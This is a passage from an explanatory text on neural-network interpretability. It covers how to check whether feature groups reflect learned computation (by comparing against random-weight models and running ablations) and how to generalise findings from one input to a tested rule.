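Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens even in later layers.

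Stability also separated the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared from one run to the next, although explanations of the features could still score highly.

A readable group is therefore not evidence of learned computation on its own. A tidy heatmap over a black dog on a white background might reflect little more than colour, which even an image network with random weights could preserve. To check, a researcher can randomise the network's weights and group the neurons active on the same input. If the new groups are just as readable and cover the same areas, their readability probably comes from the input. The ablation test is then the better guide to whether the trained network uses the original groups.

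### From one input to a general rule

A grouping that passes all these checks supports a claim only about the input tested. For example, the checks might show that removing one group lowers the Labrador score on this photograph by 8 points, far more than removing any random group does. The network may rely on something else in another photograph, so this result does not show that it recognises Labradors by their ears.

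Fel and colleagues found this kind of variety within a single class. They estimated which concepts mattered for each photograph labelled "espresso" and sorted the photographs by those concepts. The model's answer seemed to depend most often on the coffee in the cup. For other photographs, it depended on foam, patterns drawn in the milk, a transparent cup or the cup's handle. An accurate explanation of the answer for a photograph with a milk pattern would be wrong for many other espresso photographs.

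To extend a finding beyond the original input, the researcher can keep the group's definition fixed, apply it to new inputs and repeat the residual and ablation checks. Pairs of inputs that differ in one detail are especially useful. If the group is claimed to represent the dog's ears, covering the ears should reduce both the group's activation and the Labrador score, while covering an equally large patch of the dog's back should not. The researcher should write down the prediction before running the network.

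Looking for exceptions is also important. The group is not sufficient for the answer "Labrador" if it is strongly active on photographs that the network does not label as Labradors, and it is not necessary if the network labels a Labrador correctly while the group is inactive. Either result may still fit a narrower rule, such as "floppy ears matter when the dog's face is visible", but that rule needs to be tested on new inputs.

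The number of inputs tested limits how strong a rule can be. A rule that holds on all of 30 randomly chosen inputs could still fail on up to about 10% of similar inputs, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 inputs, the limit is about 1%. These limits do not apply to inputs the researcher chose because the rule seemed to work on them. Across two sets of images, Li found eight pairs of features whose similarity at the edited layer consistently mispredicted their effects on the output. On a third set, only one of the eight still did.
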